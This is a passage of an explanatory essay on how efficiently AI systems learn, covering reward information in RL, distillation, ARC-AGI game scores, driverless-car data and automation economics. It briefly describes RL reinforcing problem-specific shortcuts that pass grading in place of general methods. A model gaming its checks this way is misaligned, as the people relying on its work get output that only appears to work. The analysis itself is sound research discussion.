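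The paper's headline result is less secure. It reports that training the 13 numbers raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. But one of its tables lists 88.2% for the untrained model and 76% for a smaller one, so the true gain may be only about three points. With 120 trained numbers, models that learned from worked solutions scored 84% on the same test, compared with 95% for models trained with RL. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model copying a solution has to store the solution's incidental details as well as its method.

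Twenty-six bytes are too few to teach a model mathematics, so the ability must already have been in the network. RL made the model use it more reliably. Qwen's pretraining data may also have included similar problems, as the paper acknowledges, and Llama models needed larger updates for the same effect. The experiment therefore supports the view that a few bits can be very useful, but only when the model already has most of the skill.

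Selection is a simpler example. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of N finished candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits. Picking the best of eight training runs therefore adds no more than three bits, but the chosen run may score far above the rest.

### How pretraining and RL work together

Pretraining makes RL informative by raising the pass rate, p. If more pretraining raises p on some task from 0.001 to 0.25, each grade provides 0.81 bits instead of 0.011, about 70 times as much. This is why developers often add a stage between pretraining and RL, called mid-training, in which the model predicts text that resembles the tasks to come. Some programs that learned video games by RL without pretraining needed millions of hours of play for games a person can learn in minutes.

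A common finding is that RL mostly strengthens abilities a model already has, so if the pretrained model never succeeds, there is nothing to strengthen. But RL can still teach a model to complete long tasks that it practically never completed before, by making it more reliable at steps it could already do some of the time. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, independently. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If RL on shorter tasks raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes the long task 36% of the time.

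This improvement stops once the steps are nearly perfect. To learn a task that requires a step it never takes, the model needs information from a source other than its grades.

### Making the feedback denser

Partial credit is the simplest improvement. A mark from 0 to 10 has eleven possible values, so it carries at most about 3.5 bits. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very finely graded score, which is still very little when spread over 10,000 tokens.

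Grading each step helps more in principle, since 50 graded steps could provide up to 50 bits and would show where an attempt went wrong. But it is difficult because a person or program has to judge a half-finished argument. Patel points out that DeepSeek's report on R1 explains why useful graders of this kind have been hard to build.

Written feedback can carry even more information. At 3 bits per token, a 40-token comment that names the mistake contains about 120 bits. GRPO can't use the comment directly because it requires a numerical reward. A developer can instead have the model revise its answer using the comment, then train it on the revision. This requires a reviewer who can find the mistake and a model good enough at in-context learning to act on the advice.

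Researchers have measured the gains most clearly for distillation, which trains one model (the student) to match the outputs of another (the teacher). In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), the student writes an attempt and the teacher assigns a probability to each token in it. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student gets feedback on every token, in situations that arise from its own attempts.

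The post cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team for a model with 8 billion parameters. After 17,920 GPU hours of RL, the model scored 67.6% on AIME problems from 2024. From the same starting point, distillation from a teacher model took 1,800 GPU hours and reached 74.4%. The 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher.

Thinking Machines also ran a more controlled comparison. It trained a model on mathematics by RL for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than ten steps, using 50 to 100 times less computation in total. In a variant, the copy practised on a single problem, with 5,120 attempts, and still came close to the teacher's score on AIME.

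These savings are large, but smaller than the bit count would suggest. Feedback on each of several thousand tokens provides thousands of times as many bits as one grade, yet the number of steps fell only seven- to tenfold, so most of the extra bits evidently didn't matter. In *Relaxed On-Policy Distillation*, Ko, Abdali and colleagues report that the feedback on most tokens in such training provides almost no useful correction, while strongly negative feedback on a few tokens can dominate and suppress reasoning that might have worked.

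Distillation also depends on a teacher that already has the skill. In the controlled comparison, RL had to find the strategy before distillation could pass it on efficiently. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) recommends using pass-or-fail RL for models strong enough to explore, then token-by-token teaching to transfer the result to a smaller model. DeepSeek followed a similar order with its specialist models. This reduces the training needed to reuse each discovery, but not the search needed at the frontier, where no better teacher exists.

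### Whether skills from RL carry over to other tasks

If training on one kind of task also improves a hundred others, a method that learns slowly from weak feedback may be good enough. If the training improves only that task, developers must build a checker and run a search for every skill they want, and whether that makes economic sense depends on the kind of work.

RL clearly carries over to new problems of the same kind. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a minimum for how well it must do so. Their argument is that an update too small to memorise the training problems must have captured something general. With m training problems, an update that takes C bits to store, and enough attempts per problem to average out luck, the accuracy on new problems is, with 95% confidence, at least the training accuracy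 minus approximately

√[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln 40) / 2m]

With the 7,500 problems in GSM8K, the penalty is about 10 percentage points for a 208-bit update, the size of the 13 numbers above. For an update of three million 16-bit parameters, the penalty would be thousands of percentage points, too large to guarantee anything. Zhu and colleagues compressed their updates enough to get guarantees within 6 to 11% of the measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

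The guarantee covers only new problems drawn from the same source as the training set. For any other source, the method requires graded examples from that source, which amounts to testing the model on it.

There is also some evidence that the gains carry over to somewhat different problems. In some of their experiments, Morris and colleagues trained only on the hardest problems from one mathematics collection, and scores rose on several other contests. On AMC, another American competition, the score went from 30% to 54.5% with only 13 trained numbers. They also cite 2025 research by Chu and colleagues, which found that RL carries over to unfamiliar tasks better than training on worked examples does. Even so, RL may not carry over very far. Zhu and colleagues cite other work that found RL-trained models generalising poorly even within the field they were trained in.

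Researchers have argued about whether RL on one task helps with distant ones more than they have measured it. Ord predicts that RL will produce depth without breadth. He cites DeepMind's game-playing programs from before language models. Training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another, and a program with superhuman skill at Go couldn't play noughts and crosses. He thinks pretraining gave models breadth because web text covers thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically chosen to train on. But the game-playing programs had no earlier training, so they're a poor guide to how RL will affect a network that already has broad knowledge.

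*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* agrees that RL "does not magically generalize far" but says that pretraining doesn't either. On this account, pretraining looks general only because predicting web text involves so many different tasks. RL on a wide enough range of tasks might then look general too.

Models can win coding competitions and still leave obvious bugs in a large program. Patel suggests that transfer is limited because models try shortcuts fitted to one type of problem far more often than a careful general approach. Both can pass, so RL reinforces the shortcuts, and the general approach becomes even rarer. If he is right, training on more attempts at the same tasks would make the problem worse, while adding tasks on which the shortcuts fail would help.

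Researchers could settle this by training copies of one model with RL on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, then testing each copy on kinds that none of them had practised. If scores on the unpractised tasks kept rising with the number of kinds used in training, developers could eventually stop adding tasks, but if those scores stayed flat, each new skill would need its own training.

### What the bit count limits

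The bit count limits how much a model can learn from grades alone. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million bits could encode at most about 1.6 million random digits, and are far too few to learn English, chemistry and the workings of common software from scratch. RL with a pass-or-fail grade at the end therefore can't replace pretraining, and it is a poor way to add a large body of new facts.

How much a model's performance can improve depends on how far the model already is from the skill, so the small amount of information in each grade doesn't limit the improvement. Nobody can measure this distance in advance. If a pretrained model needs only a few thousand well-chosen bits of information to learn a new profession, weak feedback just means that training takes more attempts. If the profession requires knowledge the model lacks entirely, even a million times more pass-or-fail training may be the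 wrong remedy.

People seem to learn faster than models because they use more of what happens during an attempt, not because their grades are more informative. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur starting her second company. Whether her first one succeeded is about one bit of information, and almost nothing she learned came from it. She learned from what customers said, which hires worked out and why a product was late, all of which she could use even if the company failed. A model also gets a lot of information during an attempt, such as error messages and the results of its actions, but standard RL reduces it to the final grade. A method that also trained the model to predict the results of its actions could use much more of each attempt and wouldn't be subject to the one-bit limit.

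## Learning unfamiliar games and puzzles

Games allow a cleaner comparison between people and AI than language does, because researchers can count how much each has practised. For years, AI programs needed far more practice than people. In September 2026, a language model learned a set of new games in fewer moves than people typically took. The dispute is now about how unfamiliar those games were to the model.

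### AlphaStar's 13,300 years of practice

In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league in StarCraft II's online ranking. It had played against versions of itself for about 13,300 years of game time, according to a LessWrong essay that argues against the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. DeepMind's paper doesn't give a total, so the essay reconstructs it from the training set-up:

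1. Twelve learners trained for 44 days, or 3.8 million seconds.
2. Each learner processed 50,000 game steps per second. It used every step twice, so only about 25,000 of them were new.
3. A step covered an average of 0.369 seconds of game time.
4. The product, 12 × 25,000 × 0.369 × 3.8 million, is 4.2 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 13,300 years.

Before this, AlphaStar had learned to imitate 971,000 human games of about ten minutes each, which adds another 18 years. A person can become competitive in well under a year of play. Cotra's count of 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft agrees with the essay's total if a lifetime means about 12,000 hours of play.

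The total covers all twelve learners, so each had about 1,100 years of practice. DeepMind also wanted the strongest player it could build and had plenty of computation, so it had little reason to limit the number of games.

### Practice inside a learned model

EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program, was designed to learn from as little play as possible. It trains a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. Before each move, it uses the world model to simulate the consequences of several possible actions, running more simulations for the promising ones. It also re-evaluates old experience with its current, better model.

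The standard test gives a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games. Each action lasts four frames, so the program gets a little under two hours of play per game at normal speed. Researchers scale the scores so that random play is 0 and a human tester is 1. EfficientZero V2 had a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, both above the human level, but its results varied widely between games.

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human tester |
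|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

It beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games, and a few huge wins pulled up the mean. In nine games, the human score was higher than every deep-learning program's in the comparison. The programs mostly win at games that reward quick reactions and give points often. They lose when points are rare or when the player has to explore a large maze. Someone playing Private Eye can guess that a detective should look for clues, but the program can't start learning how to earn points until it stumbles on something that earns them.

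Byrnes objects to counting only the two hours of real play. He gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that played 40 million games against itself. Even if it had learned the rules from only 100 real games and played the rest in its own model, he would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how it learns. A person who imagined one chess game every second would need about 15 months without sleep to reach 40 million. Another commenter suggests that the brain might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, but Byrnes finds this implausible.

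The two-hour figure matters to a developer who has plenty of computation and very little data. But if we're asking whether the program learns the way a person does, Byrnes is right that the imagined games count too.

Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap published in 2025, never plays the real game during training at all. It learns Minecraft in three steps:

1. A large network trains on 2,500 hours of recorded play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions, and learns to predict how the picture will change after each action.
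2. The recordings also mark events such as finding an item, which tell the program what to reward.
3. The program practises by reinforcement learning entirely inside the network's predictions.

It then plays the real game and sometimes collects diamonds, which takes thousands of actions in the right order. Earlier programs that imitated recorded play used 100 times as much data and did much worse.

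In another experiment, the researchers gave the network the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,500 hours. It still learned most of what a network given all the actions had learned about their effects. So a program could learn how a world behaves mainly by watching, and need only a little play with recorded actions to learn what the controls do. Even so, 2,500 hours is much more than most people play before they find a diamond.

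### What people already know about a new game

People start a game with a lot of useful assumptions. They expect the human-shaped figure to be the one they control, ladders to be for climbing, and spikes to be dangerous. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues measured how much this helps by taking a simple platform game and hiding the familiar cues. They did this in several ways:

- They replaced meaningful objects with plain blocks.
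- They added distracting blocks that did nothing.
- They covered the background with textures, so players couldn't see which surfaces and ladders they could use.
- They made things that behave alike look different.
- They turned the whole game by 90 degrees.

Several of these changes slowed people down considerably even on their own. When the researchers hid all the main cues about objects at once, the time people needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising sequences of moves. Removing the meanings of objects barely affected a curiosity-driven program that played a smaller, related game, because the program had never used those meanings. It slowed down only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike.

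A tenfold slowdown is large, but AlphaStar needed thousands of times as much practice as a person. The players in the hardest version also kept a lot of prior knowledge, because no experiment can make an adult forget that objects persist, that actions have effects or how to find their way around a space. The tenfold figure therefore probably underestimates what prior knowledge is worth, and the experiment can't show how an adult without any of it would compare with a program.

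Tsividis and colleagues (2021) tried the reverse, building some of people's general knowledge of objects, physics, agents and goals into a program. The program still had to work out the rules of each new game. It learned Atari-style games about as fast as people did.

Byrnes doesn't think we can learn much about deep learning from this, because the program didn't use it. A commenter disagrees, arguing that the two experiments support each other. Ordinary learning methods do about as well as people when they start with suitable knowledge, and people perform unimpressively when they can't use what they already know. The commenter concludes that the human advantage probably lies mostly in knowledge, not in a special way of learning.

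I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶ ̶a̶ good argument about simple video games, but it leaves out the hardest part.

Tsividis and colleagues supplied the right concepts by hand, but nobody can do that for every field a person might learn, so a general learner would have to acquire them through training.

### Chollet's definition and the first ARC puzzles

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By his definition, a system is more intelligent if it needs less prior knowledge and experience to reach a given level of skill, and if it can do this on tasks less like those it has seen before. If a program needs millions of games to learn to play superb chess, its skill at chess is little evidence of intelligence by this measure.

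Chollet built the ARC-AGI puzzles to test this. They rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, along with simple geometry and physics. People and machines should therefore start from roughly the same assumptions.

In versions 1 and 2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Version 2, released in March 2025, combines several rules or makes one depend on another. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from version 1 and about 300 seconds for one from version 2.

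Scores on both versions stayed low for a while and then rose quickly. The winner of a 2020 contest on version 1 solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through huge numbers of short programs. The best result in the 2024 contest was 53.5%, achieved with test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters on a puzzle's own examples before it answers. On version 2, the top verified score for a commercial model at the end of 2025 was 37.6%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on version 1 and 90.4% on version 2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

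### The games of ARC-AGI-3

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had predicted that the new version's scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn from their actions.

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the rules. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, she can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until she acts, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and in later levels she must combine what she learned earlier.

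No one explains the controls, the rules or what counts as winning. The instructions to a model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." They then explain only how to submit a move and that the model will see its own reply on the next turn. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys, so they lack many of the cues that Dubey and colleagues had to hide.

The designers also tried to make every game new. They checked for pairs of games that were too similar, meaning that one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. A player making random moves was not supposed to solve a level more than once in 10,000 tries.

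There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. ARC Prize uses half of the private games to test commercial models and keeps the other half for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different.

### How moves become a score

Only moves in the game count toward a model's score, so it can reason for any length of time between moves without penalty. Restarting a level counts as a move, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains.

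For each level that a model completes, the official scoring program calculates:

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here a is the number of moves the model took and h is the human baseline. (*VISTA* (2026) gives this formula. The version in the foundation's paper also squares the cap, which would allow scores up to 1.32.) A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. ARC Prize stops a model once it passes five times the baseline, and an unfinished level scores zero.

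Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, for a total of 21. Suppose a model finishes only the first three levels and takes twice as many moves as the baseline on each. Its score for the game is 25% × (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or about 7%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model can't make up for missing the last level by being very fast on the others. The final result is the average over all games.

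A model can therefore score above zero without winning a game, so a low score is not the percentage of games won. If every game had six levels, a model could score 0.5% by finishing only the first level, at the human pace, in about one game out of ten.

"Humans can solve 100% of the games" means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solved them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco, and the foundation accepted a game if at least two of them completed every level. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed it, so it excludes everyone who got stuck, and the average tester would score well below 100%.

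### Scores from March to September 2026

At launch, no frontier model reached 1%. Within six months, one had passed 60% under the same basic rules.

| Model | Standard harness | With the developer's memory features | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 0.50% | | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | | Alberto |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | | Alberto |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) | The Decoder |
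| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% | | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |

The figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 come from the newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes a model chooses to write and discards the rest of its reasoning after every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when OpenAI used two of its own settings. One keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and the other summarises old material when the conversation gets too long.

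It is unclear whether the 7.8% and the 38.3% come from the same games. OpenAI reported a tripling in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), but 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8. If OpenAI measured the higher score on the easier public games, that score doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Opus 5.

### What 62.7% and 99.9% mean

ARC Prize itself tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, on the private games it reserves for commercial models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the best scores from six reasoning settings as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's memory features. At the highest setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

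Memory affected scores more than the amount of reasoning did. With the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the setting. With OpenAI's features, they never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning turned off. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with other models, because all were tested under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the 7.8% came from the standard harness. Under the same conditions, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

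The 99.9% figure seems more appropriate for a comparison with people, because a person keeps her train of thought from one move to the next. Chollet accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3, but he does not accept software built around the benchmark. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result, though it still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

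With OpenAI's memory features and the highest reasoning setting, Astra took fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. It now finds that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

This is a striking result for sample efficiency, but counting moves favours Astra because it can think at length before each one. The human testers had about 20 minutes per game and earned a $5 bonus for each game they solved, which gave them a reason to save time but not moves. Trying something was often quicker for them than working it out. Part of Astra's advantage may therefore come from thinking carefully where the testers experimented. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, if Astra played each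 of the 55 games once, while a human tester cost about $13 before bonuses.

### Fast learning or familiar material

The simplest interpretation is that models can now learn new tasks from very few tries. Astra had to discover the rules of private games designed to be unlike existing ones. Its notes show that it recorded the objects, positions and rules it found in a compact notation of its own, then used them to plan several moves ahead. In effect, it built a world model of each game in its notes, whereas EfficientZero V2 has to train one into its parameters. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize praised "how efficiently it learns" to solve new environments.

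The other interpretation is that developers had trained the models on so much similar material that little was left to learn. The foundation believes this happened with versions 1 and 2, whether or not developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style and then train it on its own correct solutions. After millions of repetitions, the training covers most of the rules a test could contain. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning referred to the correct ARC colour for each number.

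For version 3, the best evidence of this kind concerns Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 scored 43.4, about level with Anthropic's Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. It improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, although, as The Decoder notes, Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize instead credits Opus 5's result to better logical reasoning.

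When Astra states a game's rules before its first move, it is clearly using prior knowledge. But people do the same when they see a ladder and assume they can climb it, so a strong prior doesn't disqualify a learner. The important question is how widely the prior applies. General reasoning should help Astra with many unfamiliar tasks, while practice on grid games might help only with other grid games.

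The ARC-AGI-3 score can't distinguish between these possibilities. Chollet's definition takes both prior knowledge and experience into account, but the score counts only experience during the test. A model that had practised on a million similar games would get the same score as one that had never seen any, if both took the same number of moves. The designers tried to address this by creating new games, which works only to the extent that developers can't anticipate them.

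The Witness results make it plausible that training on similar games explains part of Opus 5's gain, but they don't show how Astra would do there.

Astra's result is harder to explain by practice alone, because Astra scored near the maximum on games chosen to differ from the public ones. The result does not prove that a model can learn anything a person can. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real problems, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

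### What small models can do with puzzles alone

Small networks can learn to solve some ARC puzzles by practising on puzzles alone, without any broad knowledge. ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks*. Her network has only 7 million parameters and improves its answer over many passes. It trained only on puzzles in the ARC format and altered copies of them, with colours swapped or grids rotated, and never on web text. Its training included the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not the answers it was scored on. She reported scores of about 45% on version 1 of ARC and 8% on version 2.

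The score on version 1 supports the view that a learner can do well on ARC with a narrow prior, since a network that can't read a sentence solved almost half of a set of puzzles meant to measure general intelligence. The score also shows that deep learning doesn't always need an enormous corpus, because the original puzzles number only in the hundreds or low thousands. But the drop to 8% on version 2 suggests that what the network learned didn't extend to more complicated rules.

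The winner of the 2025 competition on version 2 trained a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, on artificial puzzles, also used test-time training, and scored 24%. Opus 5 scored far higher, at 90.4%, but Anthropic hasn't said how many similar puzzles Opus 5 trained on, so the difference could come from broader knowledge, more practice or both.

On an early preview of version 3, a small image network won the competition with 12.58%, more than any frontier model scored at the launch seven months later. The games were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The network used reinforcement learning to learn which actions would change the picture, then tried those first. ARC Prize describes this as an informed search that relies on chance to find a winning combination. Such a program can finish levels without understanding the game, but it uses many more moves than a person would.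 Astra used few moves, so this kind of search can't explain its score.

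## Driving, office work and AI research without human-level sample efficiency

Employers pay for competent work, and even a system that learns slowly can become competent if its developers have enough data and the work stays much the same. Driving is the best-documented example, because there are public figures for how far self-driving vehicles have driven and how often they crash.

### Miles of practice

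In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, after 16 years of learning how objects and people move. He gives no source for the 20 hours, and others in the debate assume 30 or more.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is more than 300 lifetimes of human driving, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software drives customers' cars while the owner watches the road. It had covered 18 billion miles by late November 2026, 7.2 billion of them in cities, according to Tesla's own counter, cited in Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*.

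Tesla also runs robotaxis, and in December it claimed they had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari wrote in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included miles with a human supervisor. The figures in the table are based on an average speed of 30 miles per hour and 90,000 waking hours in 16 years.

| Experience | Miles | Multiple of 20 hours' practice | Multiple of 16 waking years |
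|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla robotaxis | 10 million | 17,000 | 4 |
| Waymo, driverless | 271 million | 450,000 | 100 |
| Tesla, supervised | 18 billion | 30 million | 6,700 |

Patel says people need at least three or four orders of magnitude less data than Tesla and Waymo, even counting all 16 years of a teenager's life. That fits Tesla's supervised miles but not Waymo's driverless ones, which come to only about 100 times a teenager's waking life. Waymo also has tens of billions of simulated miles, and counting them would raise its ratio into the thousands.

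Miles on the road are a poor measure of training data. Tesla's counter adds up the trip distances that cars report when they park, so it doesn't show how much of that driving Tesla used for training. Waymo drove many of its miles on paid rides, using a system that could already drive.

Elon Musk once estimated that safe unsupervised driving at scale might take roughly 10 billion miles of training data because many difficult situations are rare, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026). Tesla's customers have since driven nearly twice that distance and must still watch the road. This makes mileage look like a weak guide to when a system will be ready, although the total includes years of driving on older software and so doesn't show that the current version has had enough practice.

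### A missing algorithm or a small computer

The LessWrong essay that argues against Byrnes attributes much of the data requirement to the limits of the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each, about 3,000 times fewer than the number of synapses in a brain. Large language models typically run on something like eight H200 chips, with 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total.

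Under a scaling law like Chinchilla's, a smaller network needs more data to reach a given error, and no amount of data will get it below a certain error. If driving follows a similar law, more miles and better simulators will only bring a car closer to the limit set by its computer. The essay also points out that both companies already train their software inside learned simulators, much as Dreamer 4 practised Minecraft, so the lack of a world model doesn't explain why they need so much data.

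In a reply to the essay, Byrnes accepts that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of lessons with Waymo's training data is unfair, because the teenager also has a lifetime of other experience. He instead compares the teenager with a general-purpose learning program that spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then gets 30 hours of practice in real cars. Byrnes says no existing program could learn to drive this way. If one could, he argues, a company would have used it, because this would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. He concludes that the brain does something no current algorithm can do with the same data.

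The essay's author agrees that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but disputes that the method would have been easier, since the resulting network might not fit in a car. The author gives a 60% chance that EfficientZero V2, enlarged to use over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Even if that is right, two years of driving is hundreds of times more than 20 hours.

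The size of the car's computer may well explain why a finished system still makes mistakes, but it explains the amount of training data less well, because the learning doesn't have to happen in the car. Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that larger models work better and that it uses teacher and student models to make the most of the onboard computer. If a large model in a data centre could learn to drive from a few dozen hours of practice, it could generate as many simulated lessons as a small model in the car needed. Waymo would have a strong incentive to do this, so probably nobody knows how to build such a teacher. Byrnes has the better argument here, although it doesn't show how different the missing algorithm would have to be from current ones.

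Tesla is now trying a larger network. It says version 15 of its software has roughly ten times more parameters than earlier versions, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). But the new version also includes several other changes, so an improvement wouldn't show that the larger network caused it.

### How well driverless cars work

Waymo has about 4,000 vehicles in more than 10 American cities and provides over 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae. It completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, though its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

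By its own figures, Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. That is 82% fewer, and the reduction is 95% for crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The human figure includes an adjustment for injury crashes not reported to the police.

An independent study found a smaller but still large advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, removed duplicate reports from federal crash records for 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo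 had driven relatively little.

These comparisons are with average drivers in average cars, including distracted drivers and old cars. Some critics say they mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo's cars also have laser sensors, radar, detailed maps of each city and a separate system that checks every planned manoeuvre. A teenager learns without any of these, so crash rates measure how well the whole service works, not how much its network learned from each mile.

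In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to *Data* (2026), a Tucson.com news report. CBT News mentions several recalls and federal scrutiny of particular incidents. IIHS warns that the current reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion.

Waymo's system learned to drive far less efficiently than a teenager does, but most available evidence suggests it now drives more safely than people do, at least on the streets where it operates. It didn't need human-level sample efficiency because a left turn in Phoenix today is much like one last year, and Waymo can install the same software in every car. Waymo's driverless mileage, divided among 4,000 vehicles, is about 68,000 miles per car, less than a tenth of what one person drives in a lifetime.

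### Sharing the cost of slow learning

*The data black hole at the center of AI* applies the same reasoning to office work. Patel imagines a person who must read every public program on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to become a competent developer. Training them would make no sense, because a human career is short and one person can work on only one project at a time. But a model can learn from all that code and then work in billions of sessions.

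The average cost of a task is the training cost divided by the number of times the model does the task, plus the cost of running the model each time. Suppose a developer spends $50 million teaching a model to prepare one type of financial report. Training adds 10 cents to the cost of each report if customers need 500 million of them, but $50,000 if they need only 1,000. A training method that needed a hundredth of the data might make it worthwhile to teach the skill for 1,000 reports, but it would barely change the price per report for 500 million.

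The LessWrong essay similarly concludes that rapid automation could happen even if models always needed 100 times as much data as people. It argues that people keep a secure economic advantage only where automating the work would cost more than their wages and the work changes faster than models can learn it.

Patel makes an exception for work that keeps presenting problems unlike those in the training data. He thinks software engineering is such a job, even though many people expect AI to replace programmers first, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now. Much of a programmer's work is common, such as writing a standard web form or fixing a familiar error. But each large program has its own history and undocumented decisions, and what a programmer learns about one may be useless everywhere else.

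A model can learn some of this from its prompt. If a company's customs fit into a few pages, in-context learning may be enough without new training. Slow learning matters more when the relevant experience builds up over months and nobody has written it down.

### Buying skills one at a time

Patel cites job advertisements from data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge as evidence that developers need expert data. The advertisements are for experts to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic reports on company mergers, and consultants to prepare template market research.

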